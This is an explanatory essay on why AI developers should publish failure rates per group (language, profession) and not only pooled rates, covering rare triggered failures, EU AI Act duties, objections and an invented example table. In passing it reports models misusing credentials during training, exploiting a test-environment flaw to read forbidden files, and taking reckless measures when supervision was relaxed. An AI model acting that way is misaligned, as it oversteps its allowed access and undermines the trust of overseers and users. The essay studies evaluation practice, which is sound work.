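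A separate classifier had looked for clear-cut misuse of passwords and other credentials throughout training. It flagged Mythos 5.1 in 0.43% of all training episodes, and in none from a fixed set of older tasks. The classifier was stricter about what counted as misuse, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the results from the older tasks, where nothing was flagged, could easily have concluded that the model didn't have the problem. Anthropic discovered the problem by reading training episodes, not by sampling ordinary use.

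When a model has a disposition to fail under particular conditions, one case can matter more than the overall rate. A single failure in a million random tests suggests that ordinary mistakes are very rare, but it could also be the first sign of a trigger that causes failure every time. The evaluator can't tell which from the failure rate alone, and has to repeat the case, change one feature at a time, and measure how often the model fails when the suspected trigger is present.

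An outside partner of Anthropic's found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have had access to. The partner followed up by searching its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test. It also acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had not.

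A low failure rate can make the remaining failures more dangerous. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was so reliable that staff often gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models, and that when it did fail, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task. A developer who relaxes supervision because failures are rare needs to know how bad they could be, as well as how often they happen.

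Anthropic's main test for misaligned behaviour in Fable 5.1 used about 4,100 simulated sessions. The company warns that most were in English, so the results give too little weight to misbehaviour that is more common in other languages. It also says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions. For these, developers need other evidence, such as reviews of what training rewarded and studies of the model's internal activations.

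### What EU rules ask for

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring per-group results for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Under Article 9, the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall, so the provider can't use a good average to justify a serious hazard. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

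Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific people or groups "when appropriate". The technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends it to be used. These duties suggest that reports should give limits for named groups. However, the Act doesn't say how many tests each group needs or how certain the results must be, and it doesn't require the provider to publish the documentation.

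The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban isn't limited to high-risk systems, and it covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it. A chatbot that learned from feedback to encourage harmful habits in vulnerable users might fall under it, even if its developer didn't intend the harm.

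General-purpose models such as Fable 5.1 come under separate EU rules, which took effect in August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks* from the most advanced models, meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Developers who sign it must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could undermine that judgement, much as OpenAI's own framework requires. The code doesn't require failure rates by language or profession, so a developer can follow it and still publish only pooled rates.

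### Objections to per-group reporting

A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible might argue that the pooled rate is the right figure to reduce. This is correct if every failure does the same amount of harm, because the total is then proportional to the number of failures. In general, the expected harm from N conversations is

N × Σ wₖrₖhₖ

where hₖ is the average harm from a failure in group k. Suppose one model fails in 1,000 of a million conversations, all with ordinary users, and another fails in 500, all with people in crisis. If a failure does 50 times as much harm to someone in crisis, the second model does 25 times as much harm with half as many failures. Someone who cares only about the total therefore still needs per-group rates whenever the harm differs between groups. Many people also think it is worse for one person to have ten failures than for ten people to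 have one each, and the total can't show that difference.

The pooled rate should still be the basis for some decisions. If engineers can prevent either 1,000 failures spread across all users or ten equally harmful failures in a small group, they should usually prevent the 1,000.

Another objection is that a long table will produce false alarms. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1% in each of 50 groups, and each group gets 1,000 tests. There is about an even chance that at least one group will show a rate of 1.8% or more, and a newspaper could report that the model fails that group almost twice as often as everyone else. The developer can guard against this by publishing a margin of error for each group and retesting the worst ones on fresh data. A group that reached 1.8% by chance would have only about a 1.4% chance of doing so again. Leaving out the table would avoid false alarms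 but hide the groups whose true failure rates are high.

Collecting data about groups can threaten privacy, especially when it concerns religion, health or ethnicity. But many useful tables need no information about users. Anthropic's seven-language test uses prepared requests, so publishing its results by language would reveal nothing about Claude's users. Developers can also identify the tool or type of file in a log without knowing who the user is.

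When a developer needs sensitive information, it can ask volunteers or pay people to take part in a test. The AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems use some sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data won't work. Published results can still reveal who is in a very small group. If a table lists three failures among four users with a rare disease, their colleagues might identify them, and removing the row doesn't help if readers can subtract the other rows from the total. The developer may have to merge that group with another in the public table and show the full version only to an auditor. Privacy can limit how much detail a developer publishes, but it rarely justifies publishing only a pooled rate.

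The objection that publishing failure rates helps attackers is strongest when the failure is helping someone do harm. If a card showed that a model complied with a third of dangerous requests in one language, attackers would use that language. However, determined attackers can already translate a request and try it in 20 languages within minutes, while ordinary users and the companies that serve them have no easy way to learn about the weakness. A developer can reasonably fix the problem before publishing the figure, or give the details to a regulator first. Many other failures, such as refusing Hindi speakers too often or getting drug doses wrong in Korean, offer attackers little or nothing.

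Secrecy also harms people outside the affected group. Fable 5's original hidden limit on AI development was meant to affect only 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the launch, notes that many people were confident the real figure was much higher. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could suspect that the limit had caused it, but had no way to check.

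### What a per-group table should contain

An adequate table gives each group's share of use, number of tests, number of failures, and an upper limit on its failure rate. It also has a row for everyone the developer didn't test. Here is an invented example for an assistant that people use mainly in English and Hindi.

| Group | Share of use | Different requests tested | Failures | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
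|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Hindi, Devanagari script | 6% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 3.5% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.60% |
| All other languages | 0.5% | 0 | – | Unknown | 100% |

Hindi in Latin letters has the lowest measured rate of the three tested groups, but it also has the highest limit because it had the fewest tests. A reader who saw only the measured rates would think it was the safest group. To be 95% sure that all three limits hold at once, the developer has to set each one somewhat higher.

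The developer should publish a second table like this one for refusals of harmless requests. Beside each failure rate, the developer should describe the most serious failure in that group and say how often human graders disagreed with the automated grader.

The notes to the table should define a failure and give the source of the requests, the dates, the versions of the model and the test, and the safeguards that were switched on. They should also say who chose the groups and whether they did so before seeing the results. If the groups were found through a search, their failure rates have to come from fresh tests. The developer should state how far each group's share of use can change before the overall claim no longer holds, and publish the new shares when they change.
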